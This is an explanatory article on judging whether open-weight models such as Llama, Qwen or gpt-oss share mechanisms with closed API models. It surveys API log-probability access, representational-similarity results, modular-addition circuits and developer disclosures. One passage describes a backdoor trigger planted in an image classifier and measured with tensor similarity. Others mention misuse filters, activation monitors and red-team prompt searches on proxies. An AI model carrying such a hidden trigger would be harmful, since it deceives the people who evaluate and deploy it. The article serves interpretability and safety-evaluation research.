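# Judging whether an open model shares the mechanisms of a closed model available only through an API

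## Closed targets, open proxies and what an API shows

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights of some of their models, as Meta did with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models and record or alter their internal computation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models. They sell access through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text with at most a few numbers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation, mostly requires the weights. Safety researchers who want to explain a closed model (the target) therefore often study an open-weight one (the proxy) and apply their conclusions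 to the target.

Applying a finding about the open model to the closed one assumes that both produce the behaviour by the same mechanism, meaning the same internal computation at some stated level of detail. It is easy to mistake weaker similarities for a shared mechanism. Two models can give the same answers and work quite differently inside. Even models that descend from the same trained weights can compute an answer differently after further training.

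Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, ran into the problem when he asked whether the words models use to describe their own processing track anything in it. He began with three closed models, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. In each of 145 runs, a model had to make 1,000 numbered observations, in a single reply, of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" It could invent words where it needed them, and had to settle on one last word or none. Under a neutral prompt, all 34 final words were experiential, such as WONDERING or PRESENCE. When the prompt described the model as just processing, with no inner life, 91% of 37 final words were mechanical. Words like "shimmer", "loop" and "pulse" recurred in all three model families.

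He could not see these models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, so he turned to Llama 3.1. He had it produce the word "glint" both while examining itself and while describing sunrise over a lake, and took the difference between the average activations as a direction. Adding that direction to the 70-billion-parameter Llama's activations as it wrote raised the density of introspective words by about 0.6 standard deviations. In 50 runs without this intervention, Llama used more "loop" words when the size of its activations changed less from one token to the next (r = 0.44). There was almost no correlation when it wrote about roller coasters and knitting (r = 0.05). He also found correlations in Qwen 2.5-32B, but between other words and other quantities. For instance, use of "mirror" correlated with slow oscillations in activation size (r = 0.62).

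Dadfar concedes that he cannot verify that the directions in "Llama and Qwen" are the mechanisms behind the behaviour of Claude and GPT. That wording slightly overstates his evidence, since he extracted a direction only from Llama and himself calls the Qwen results correlational. He thinks that the closed models' shared vocabulary and the replication in Qwen both favour a general mechanism. But the shared vocabulary is a similarity in behaviour, which overlapping training text could also produce, and the Qwen results replicate only the loose finding that some word tracks some quantity. Llama and Qwen differ over which word tracks what, so a reader who wants to know what "loop" corresponds to in Claude has no rule for choosing between the two proxies. As Dadfar notes, direct verification would require access to the closed models' activations. Researchers without that access can use only what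 the API returns.

### One prompt, from text to text

Suppose a user sends a short passage with a question and asks for a "yes" or "no" answer. The tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. The user normally sees only the number of tokens, which providers report because they bill by the token.

The model then turns each ID into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden size (5,120 in Qwen 2.5-32B). The vector passes through dozens of layers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the process as a running sum:

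h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the starting vector, a(k) is what the attention part of layer k adds (information from other positions in the text) and m(k) is what the rest of the layer adds. Mechanisms and Dadfar's direction are both in this part of the computation, none of which an API user can see.

After the final layer of the sum the model rescales the vector; call the result z. One more matrix, for which the name "last layer" is reserved from here on, holds a vector uₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. The dot product z · uₜ is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. Commercial APIs do not return raw logits. They return, if anything, what comes out of the next step, the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities:

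P(t) = exp(z · uₜ) / Σₛ exp(z · uₛ)

log P(t) = z · uₜ − C, where C = log Σₛ exp(z · uₛ)

The second line gives the log-probability. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 5, 3 and 1, C is about 5.14, the log-probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding. If the logits had been 105, 103 and 101, the user would have seen the same output. The constant C depends on every token in the vocabulary, so a user who sees only the K most likely tokens (the "top K") cannot calculate C or recover the logits.

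Differences survive, however. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels C:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

In the example this is 2, just as it was for the logits. Chlenski and colleagues build their method on this quantity, the log-odds, because it is available through the API and is an exact linear function of the hidden vector. However, it gives only one number from a vector of several thousand, along a direction that the user of a closed model does not know. Both tokens must also be in the top K, which is one reason they use only classification questions, where a few label words take up most of the probability.

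Finally, the system draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Two controls act just before the draw. Temperature divides the logits, so a lower temperature favours the most likely token more strongly. Logit bias, as OpenAI defines it, adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user names by its ID, and at the extremes it bans or forces the token. Logit bias and log-probabilities are much more useful together if the log-probabilities an API returns reflect the bias, because a user can then raise a low-ranked token into the visible top K and read its value.

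Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer. The probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning the model sampled, so a second call with the same prompt can give a different number. If a proxy answers straight away, its probability depends only on the prompt, so the two models' probabilities are not directly comparable.

### What the providers return in late 2026

Access has narrowed with the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that a request must omit log-probability parameters unless the user sets reasoning effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that they support log-probabilities, though OpenAI does not state this explicitly.

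Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because, they said, neither exposes any log-probabilities. But users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that only the original GPT-5 models refuse requests for log-probabilities, and that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 return them with reasoning off. One user got a server error when asking for two or more alternatives per position on every version tested except GPT-5.1, though another later got twenty from GPT-5.4. Older models are more dependable. OpenAI still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that a request for the top 20 worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

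The statement holds for Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who reuse code written for OpenAI's API, lists both the log-probability parameters and logit bias as "Ignored". A request with a logit bias still goes through and returns ordinary text, so a user could wrongly conclude that the bias was applied and made no difference.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence from the newest models was a bug and was told that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports losing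 them on 2.5 as well.

| Models | Text | Token counts | Top-K log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | yes | no | unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes | yes | implied, with reasoning off | unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | yes | yes | with reasoning off; errors at higher K | unconfirmed |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | yes | yes; K = 20 confirmed on GPT-4.1 nano | yes |
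| Claude | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gemini 3.X | yes | yes | no | unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 | yes | yes | yes, with interruptions | unconfirmed |

A user can settle an "unconfirmed" entry with one request that sets a bias of 100 on an unlikely token. That token should fill the reply, and if the reply looks normal, the bias had no effect.

With only the generated text, a user can look for fingerprints (patterns that reveal a model or its relatives), test glitch tokens (vocabulary entries that a model rarely saw in training and therefore mishandles), and remove parts of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. Token counts let the user compare tokenizers, because tokenizers that split text differently will give different counts for some strings. With top-K log-probabilities, the user can also measure how much each deletion from the prompt changes the log-odds, even when the answer stays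 the same. Recovering the last layer, or matching the geometric signature it leaves on a model's outputs, requires log-probabilities for far more than twenty tokens, so in practice the user usually needs logit bias too.

Tests that rely on log-probabilities therefore do not work on Claude or GPT-6 Astra. They do work on GPT-4.1, but applying those results to Astra makes GPT-4.1 a second proxy and requires a separate argument that the two models are similar.

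A slower substitute for log-probabilities is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. From Claude 4.7 on, Anthropic's API currently rejects temperatures below 1 and caps higher values at 1, so replies are drawn from the model's own distribution unless something else truncates it. But sampling is expensive, because the compatibility interface returns only one reply per request. Counting also works well only when the target's answers vary enough. If the true probability of "yes" is 90%, a thousand calls give the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.1. If it is 99.9%, a thousand calls yield about one "no", and the log-odds remain very uncertain.

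### A served model is more than its weights

An API call goes to a system that includes more than the model's weights, and the provider can change any part of that system. The discussion so far has treated the target as only a set of weights that receives the user's prompt.

An API provider may change the prompt before it reaches the model. It can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface moves system and developer messages from where the user placed them and removes audio. So when a researcher deletes a sentence to test its effect, the closed target may be receiving a longer or differently ordered prompt than the open proxy.

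The model name in an API request may not refer to one fixed model. OpenAI routes "gpt-5.6" to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it replaced the model behind "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. GPT-4.1 has a dated ID that identifies a version, but the default snapshot on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is just "gpt-6-astra". A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they encoded images and advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had compared the two models with a proxy on images during those three days would have partly measured the fault. To detect unannounced changes, a researcher can send the target the same set of prompts at the start and end of a study and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

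Providers can filter a closed model's output. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that can pause or block a GPT-5.6 model's text as it is being written, and its monitoring of Astra can stop a conversation for review. When Dadfar told the closed models that they had no inner life, he noticed experiential words appear and then get corrected mid-sentence. He suggests that this fits a real-time filter of the kind Anthropic has described. If he is right, the correction arises outside the model's weights, and no direction in Llama could be its mechanism.

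Precision is harder to check. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, and it can shift a model's outputs slightly. OpenAI sells Astra at several speeds, and a user cannot tell whether they all run at the same precision. An open proxy may also be quantised, but the researcher knows its precision. Dadfar ran both Llama 70B and Qwen in 4-bit form and did not verify that his correlations hold at full precision. His evidence therefore concerns a 4-bit Llama and the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok that their providers served during his runs.

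## Stating which mechanism is claimed to be shared

Dadfar thinks his evidence favours a general mechanism behind introspective language, which could mean any of three things. Llama and Claude might both have a direction that separates self-examination from other writing. Adding that direction to Claude's activations might make it write more introspective words, as it does in Llama. Or the same chain of components might produce those words in both models. A reader could accept that Claude has the direction and still doubt that adding it would have the same effect.

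A researcher who relies on a proxy should therefore write down the claim before collecting evidence for it. It should include the behaviour, the kind of prompts, the versions of both models and a result that would make the researcher abandon the claim.

### Six claims, from weak to strong

The table below uses four terms from interpretability research. A feature is a direction in a model's hidden vectors (its activations) that stands for some property of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts such a property from the activations. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

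| Claim | What would make it false | Uses in a safety evaluation that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokenizer | One string that the two tokenizers split differently | Reusing tests that depend on exact tokens; comparing probabilities token by token |
| Same architecture | A different hidden size, number of layers or type of attention | Judging whether a monitor designed for the proxy's activations would fit the target |
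| Common ancestry | Separate training from different random starting weights | Asking whether the target may have inherited a flaw, such as a backdoor, from weights it shares with the proxy |
| Similar representations | No linear map fitted on some prompts turns the proxy's vectors into the target's on new prompts | Expecting that a property a probe can read in the proxy is also readable in the target |
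| Same features with the same causal effect | Changing the matching feature by a matching amount affects the two models' answers differently | Predicting what removing or strengthening a feature would do to the target |
| Same circuit for a named behaviour | Disabling the matching components leaves the target's behaviour intact | Explaining why the target behaves as it does and predicting where the behaviour will fail |

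Claims further down the table are stronger claims about the computation, but they do not always imply the weaker ones. Two developers could train models separately, with different tokenizers, and still end up with the same circuit for some task. So a tokenizer mismatch does not rule out a shared circuit.

Some uses of a proxy need none of these claims. An evaluator may search for prompts that make the proxy misbehave and then try them on the target. The target's replies show whether the prompts work, whether or not the two models share a mechanism. By contrast, an evaluator who argues that the target will refuse a certain request under every wording needs the circuit claim to hold for prompts that nobody has tried.

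An API user can refute the tokenizer claim with a single string. The decisive tests in the table for the last three claims require the target's activations, so the user can only derive a prediction about outputs from each claim and check it. Suppose the proxy's circuit takes the answer from one sentence of the prompt. If deleting that sentence does not change the target's output, that is evidence against the circuit claim. If the deletion changes both models' outputs in the same way, the result is consistent with the circuit claim, but also with every rival claim that predicts the same outputs.

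### Equal outputs from different hidden vectors

A small example shows how much the outputs leave open. Take the toy vocabulary of "yes", "no" and "maybe" with logits 5, 3 and 1, and suppose that the proxy's hidden size is 2. Its final hidden vector z is (2, 1). Now take a matrix A that adds the second coordinate of a vector to the first, so that (x, y) becomes (x + y, y). This matrix is invertible: subtracting the second coordinate from the first undoes it. Let the target's final hidden vector be Az wherever the proxy's is z, and let its last layer be the proxy's last layer U multiplied by the inverse of A. The two changes cancel:

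(U A⁻¹)(A z) = U z

| | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden vector | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| "yes" vector and logit | (2, 1), 5 | (2, −1), 5 |
| "no" vector and logit | (1, 1), 3 | (1, 0), 3 |
| "maybe" vector and logit | (1, −1), 1 | (1, −2), 1 |

They cancel for every prompt, so even an API that returned the log-probability of every token could not tell these models apart.

The same intervention can affect the two models differently. Suppose a researcher sets the second coordinate of the proxy's vector to zero. The logits become 4, 2 and 2, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" stay at 2, and the researcher concludes that this coordinate plays no part in the choice between them. The same operation on the target gives the vector (3, 0) and the logits 6, 3 and 3, so the log-odds rise to 3. Setting the proxy's coordinate to zero subtracted (0, 1) from its vector. Someone with the target's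 weights could match this by subtracting A(0, 1) = (1, 1) from the target's vector, which gives the logits 4, 2 and 2 again. But finding this matching intervention requires knowing A, and the outputs contain no information about A.

These two models differ only in their coordinates, so a sensible definition of mechanism should count them as the same. A researcher could correctly infer that some direction in the target does what (0, 1) does in the proxy, but could not use those coordinates in the target.

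### When outputs are close but not equal

If two models with the same hidden size give every token the same probability on every input, and their final hidden vectors span the whole space, then an invertible matrix maps one model's final vectors to the other's, so the vectors differ only by a change of coordinates. This result does not cover earlier layers or real pairs of models, whose outputs are never exactly equal.

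Nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent hidden vectors only under some measures of closeness, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under one of them. The paper shows that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map comes close to relating their hidden vectors.

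The construction starts with a model whose last-layer token vectors all have the same length and point in different directions. Each hidden vector is closest in angle to the vector of the token it predicts. To produce a second model, the construction shuffles the token vectors among the directions and moves each hidden vector along with its top token. Tokens that were neighbours in the first model are now far apart, so the two models rank different tokens second. Lengthening all the token vectors then pushes nearly all the probability onto the top token, which is the same in both models, so their differences on the other tokens barely affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the hidden vectors, which is 1 when a linear map relates them perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

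Two language models that both put 99.9% on "yes" could differ in the same way. To detect such differences, Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that gives unlikely tokens more weight, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token y they take the log-odds against a fixed reference token and compute the standard deviation ψ(y) over inputs. The main term of the distance compares the log-probabilities of the two models, p and p′, after dividing each by its own ψ:

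max over y of SDₓ[ log p(y|x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y|x) / ψ′(y) ]

SDₓ is the standard deviation over inputs x. The full distance is the largest of several terms, including this one, a similar one for the reference token, and counterparts that swap the roles of tokens and inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' suitably transformed final vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the hidden size. A dissimilarity of 0 means the vectors are equivalent.

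An API user can do little with this guarantee. It is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0001 for a model with Qwen 2.5-32B's hidden size of 5,120. Computing the distance requires the log-probabilities of all tokens but one, far more than a top-K list contains. The proof also assumes that both models have the same hidden size.

In practice, models may be more alike than this worst case. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers of different widths on synthetic data, with twenty random starts for each width. The wider networks were closer to one another in the new distance, and their representations were more similar. But they also trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, yet the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. In one run the "truck"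 vectors lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other between those for cars and horses. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, higher than any in the synthetic-data experiments. The result therefore shows that models with nearly equal losses can have different representations, but it is weaker evidence about models whose full outputs nearly agree.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, offers a simpler measure, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits after shifting each model's logits to average zero. The shift cancels the constant C, so log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would be enough to compute it. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no token's probability falls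 below some minimum, and the guarantee weakens as that minimum shrinks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the minimum cannot exceed 1 in 100,000, and a KL divergence of 0.0001 still allows a squared logit distance of about 5,300.

An open model distilled from a closed one may have different internal representations, even if it imitates the closed model well. Distillation usually means training a student model to minimise its KL divergence from a teacher. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to minimise logit distance kept more of these concepts.

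### Modular addition

All of this concerns the last hidden vector, not whether two models take the same steps to reach it. Researchers have studied that question most closely in networks small enough to analyze in detail. Their standard task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can weight its inputs by their content, and the other had constant attention, which always weights them equally.

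Both networks learned to place the numbers around circles, so that a number a sits at the angle wa, where w sets the spacing. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they then proceed differently. The network with ordinary attention adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, and gives each candidate answer c a score that peaks at the right sum. They call this the Clock algorithm:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

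The network with constant attention finds the midpoint between the two numbers. For a fixed sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is on, or which slice around that line. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication. The resulting Pizza algorithm has an extra factor in its score:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

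The extra factor does not depend on c, so it does not change the top answer and only lowers the network's confidence when a and b are far apart. The factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

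Two measurements distinguished the Pizza and Clock algorithms. The first, which requires the weights, compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses were 99% similar in the Pizza network and 33% similar in the Clock network. The second, which requires only outputs, measures how much the right answer's logit varies independently of the difference a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock. The top answers alone would not have distinguished the two, but graded outputs can count against an algorithm when someone has described it precisely enough to predict how confidence will vary.

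Two later papers dispute that the networks use different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded trained networks of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues and examined whole groups of neurons that share a spacing. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in such a group, and the points formed the flat disc expected from Pizza. They also trained more than 700 networks and found that the inputs each neuron responds to most strongly followed almost the same pattern with constant and ordinary attention. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

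This weakens the most popular example of two networks that solve the same task in different ways. The earlier measurements may still hold, because two networks can share a disc in their first layer but differ in how much their confidence depends on a − b.

The other reply is that the networks share an algorithm at a coarser level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a set of spaced candidate answers that includes the right one, and neurons with different spacings pick out different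 sets, so only the right answer is in all of them. They found this pattern in networks with ordinary attention, constant attention and no attention, and the number of spacings grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. On their account, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm.

Someone who defends a proxy can make the same reply, that the two models may differ in detail and still share the mechanism at the level that matters. Whether this is good enough depends on what the proxy is used for. Researchers can study either kind of network to learn whether it combines several periodic clues. To predict which sums it is likely to get wrong, they need the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which the coarse description leaves out. Safety evaluators often need the finer description because they want to know where a model will fail.

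### Recent definitions of sameness

How coarse may a description be before "the same mechanism" stops meaning much? Three recent attempts to define sameness handle this differently.

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, begins with attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions. If heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of one model link adjectives to their nouns, there is no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same in another model, because head numbers are arbitrary. He proposes five ways in which circuits in two models may correspond. The functional one, which he considers the most important, is whether disabling each circuit changes behaviour in similar ways. The others are when the circuit emerges in training, how deep in the model it sits, how its parts connect to each other and to the rest of the model, and where it lies in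 the space of possible weights.

Trott tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of the open Pythia models with nine random seeds each. The paper behind the essay, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), reports that these heads emerged at very consistent points in training but in less consistent positions in the model. Larger models developed them earlier and faster. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not disable them, so he has not yet tested the functional correspondence that he ranks highest.

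In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that one can describe any model as a single step from input to output. At that level of description, all models with the same outputs share a mechanism, so claiming that they share one adds nothing to the observation that their outputs match. Sun and Toneva therefore define sameness relative to a chosen level, and call two descriptions equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

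To test this without first working out either model's algorithm, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, then check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score, which they call congruity, is 0 if the model's own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer only half the time. On a toy task, they hand-coded six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score can also detect partial similarity.

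They then turned to GPT-2 and Pythia models, which can both complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to do this. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia is enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion. Users of a proxy hope to make this kind of inference, which here works within a family but fails across families. Two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2, which remains unexplained.

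The strictest definition comes from Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* They count two models as the same only if their outputs agree on all possible inputs, up to a positive scaling factor. They measure this agreement with tensor similarity, which they calculate from the weights without running the models on any data. A change of coordinates like the one in the matrix example does not affect the score.

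They tested tensor similarity on a network trained to read house numbers. They added a backdoor that made the network label any image stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. It did so for 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. To measure how visible the change was, they compared versions of the network from before and after the backdoor was added, taking the average similarity within each group and subtracting the average similarity between the groups. This gap was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.24 for tensor similarity, and 0.43 for tensor similarity restricted to the output for 9. It was 0.62 for outputs on stamped images, but that comparison requires knowing the trigger. A proxy and a target that agree on every ordinary prompt could also differ by a hidden backdoor like this one.

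Tensor similarity works only for networks built entirely from additions and multiplications, which excludes most leading models. It also mainly compares what networks compute, so two networks that reach identical outputs by different steps would count as the same.

These definitions all require the target's weights or activations, so a researcher with only API access cannot apply them to it. Sun and Toneva's test can still help the researcher choose a proxy, because it can be used to compare several open families on the behaviour in question. If the families work differently, as GPT-2 and Pythia do, the behaviour alone is no reason to think the target works like one rather than the other.

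## Collecting what the developer has disclosed

It makes sense to start by reading what the developer has published. One sentence there can settle a question about the model's tokenizer, architecture or ancestry, whereas inferring the answer from outputs takes many queries and leaves more uncertainty.

### Where to look

A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, and a system card also covers the safeguards around it. Technical reports usually go further into architecture and training. Tokenizer libraries, such as OpenAI's tiktoken, contain the vocabularies. API documentation lists snapshot names, context lengths and supported parameters. Developers revise all of these, so a researcher should save a dated copy of anything the argument depends on. For example, Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, shows an update to the card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026.

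Court records sometimes contain facts about training data that developers left out of their own documents. The copyright cases *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic* established that both companies downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Llama and Claude may therefore have trained on some of the same text, which is one rival explanation for the vocabulary that Dadfar found. But the downloads do not show which model versions, if any, trained on the books.

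### What the law makes public

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but the public receives only a small part of this documentation.

| Recipient | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |
| Companies that build the model into their own products | Architecture and number of parameters; type and origin of the training data |
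| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | More detail on the same points, plus training methods, main design choices and computing power |

Most of the information that would help to judge a proxy therefore goes to regulators, who must keep it confidential, or to business customers. The public summary can still be useful, because developers filling in the European Commission's template have to say whether the model is a modification of an earlier one and which models generated any synthetic training data. An honest list of those models could reveal distillation.

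The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it began. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models three days after the duty began, when GPT-4o and o4-mini were already on sale. The law therefore requires a summary for the proxy, gpt-oss, two years before it requires one for GPT-4o or o4-mini, the targets. California has also required developers to post a high-level description of their training data since January 2026, but the description does not have to cover the architecture.

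### How much developers disclose

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Some of the fall is probably due to a harder test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the scores, reports that 55 of the indicators are new and only 9 are unchanged. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and no longer does.

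For judging a proxy, four indicators on the model itself matter more than the average. These cover basic properties such as size, a detailed description of the architecture, the cost of running the model, and the models it derives from, including any teacher used for distillation. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and training methods. These scores are for the flagship models of May 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and may not hold for later ones.

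Companies that publish weights do not necessarily explain how they made them. Meta scored 31 and Alibaba 26, so the training of Llama and Qwen, the two proxies in Dadfar's study, is also poorly documented. Anyone can read their architecture from the published files, but the target's developer usually hasn't disclosed an architecture to compare it with.

### The gpt-oss model card

gpt-oss is a natural proxy for OpenAI's closed models because the same company made it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is precise about the architecture. The larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, and the smaller has 24 layers and 20.9 billion. Both have a hidden size of 2,880. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. The larger model has 128 experts per layer, the smaller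 32, and each token uses four. As a result, only 5.1 billion of the larger model's parameters are active for any one token. Attention layers alternate between looking at the whole text and looking at a window of 128 tokens.

A reader can check these figures against one another. The vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and the model needs two vectors of 2,880 numbers for each, one to represent the token as input and one to score it as the next token. That is 2 × 201,088 × 2,880, or about 1.16 billion parameters, which matches the card. A reader can also check the figures in full against the published weights. None of this shows that GPT-4o or o3 has the same design. OpenAI names only the GPT-2 and GPT-3 architectures as a basis for the model.

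OpenAI says that the open models' tokenizer, o200k_harmony, extends the o200k tokenizer of GPT-4o and o4-mini with tokens for the "harmony" chat format, which mark where messages begin and end and who wrote them. If so, the tokenizers should split ordinary text identically and differ only in these markers. OpenAI has published the vocabulary in tiktoken, and an API user can test whether the closed models fit the claim by comparing token counts.

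The statements about training are less precise. OpenAI says it reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous biological and other weapons-related material from the training data. The filters are a definite shared component, though outsiders cannot inspect them. OpenAI also says it trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, using techniques "similar" to those for o3. It credits this training for the models' ChatGPT-like personality. That is plausible, but training on ChatGPT's outputs would also produce a similar personality.

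OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), words this differently. It compares the process to o4-mini's, first calling it "similar" and then, two sentences later, saying it uses "the same techniques" as OpenAI's best closed reasoning models. It also describes the techniques as "informed by" o3 and other internal systems. This could mean that engineers applied what they learned from building o3, or that o3 generated training examples.

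In describing the architecture and training, OpenAI leaves out:

- whether training started from random weights or from those of an existing model;
- whether o3, o4-mini or any other model wrote some of the training examples;
- which datasets it used, and how many tokens beyond "trillions";
- the number of layers, hidden size and parameter count of any closed model it mentions;
- how the reinforcement learning differed from o3's.

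The reported computing time is weak evidence on the first point. The larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so even at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, that is enough time to train on about 24 trillion tokens. OpenAI therefore used enough computing to train the model from random weights, and much more than a light revision of an existing model would need. But a developer can also start from old weights and train for a long time, so the model may still share ancestry with a closed model, though this is undocumented.

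### Gemma and Gemini

Google's open Gemma models can be compared with its closed Gemini models in the same way. *Gemma 4*, Google's announcement of the latest generation, describes the models as built from the same "research and technology as Gemini 3". *Gemma (base)*, a Google page on the first two generations, connects them to Gemini in almost the same words. Because Google reuses this wording across generations, it reveals little about any one of them.

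"Technology" could cover training code, chips, data filters or a tokenizer. Two models can share all of these and still have no common ancestry, if they started from different random weights. A shared recipe doesn't guarantee similar internals either. Nielsen and colleagues found that two runs of the same image classifier differed internally.

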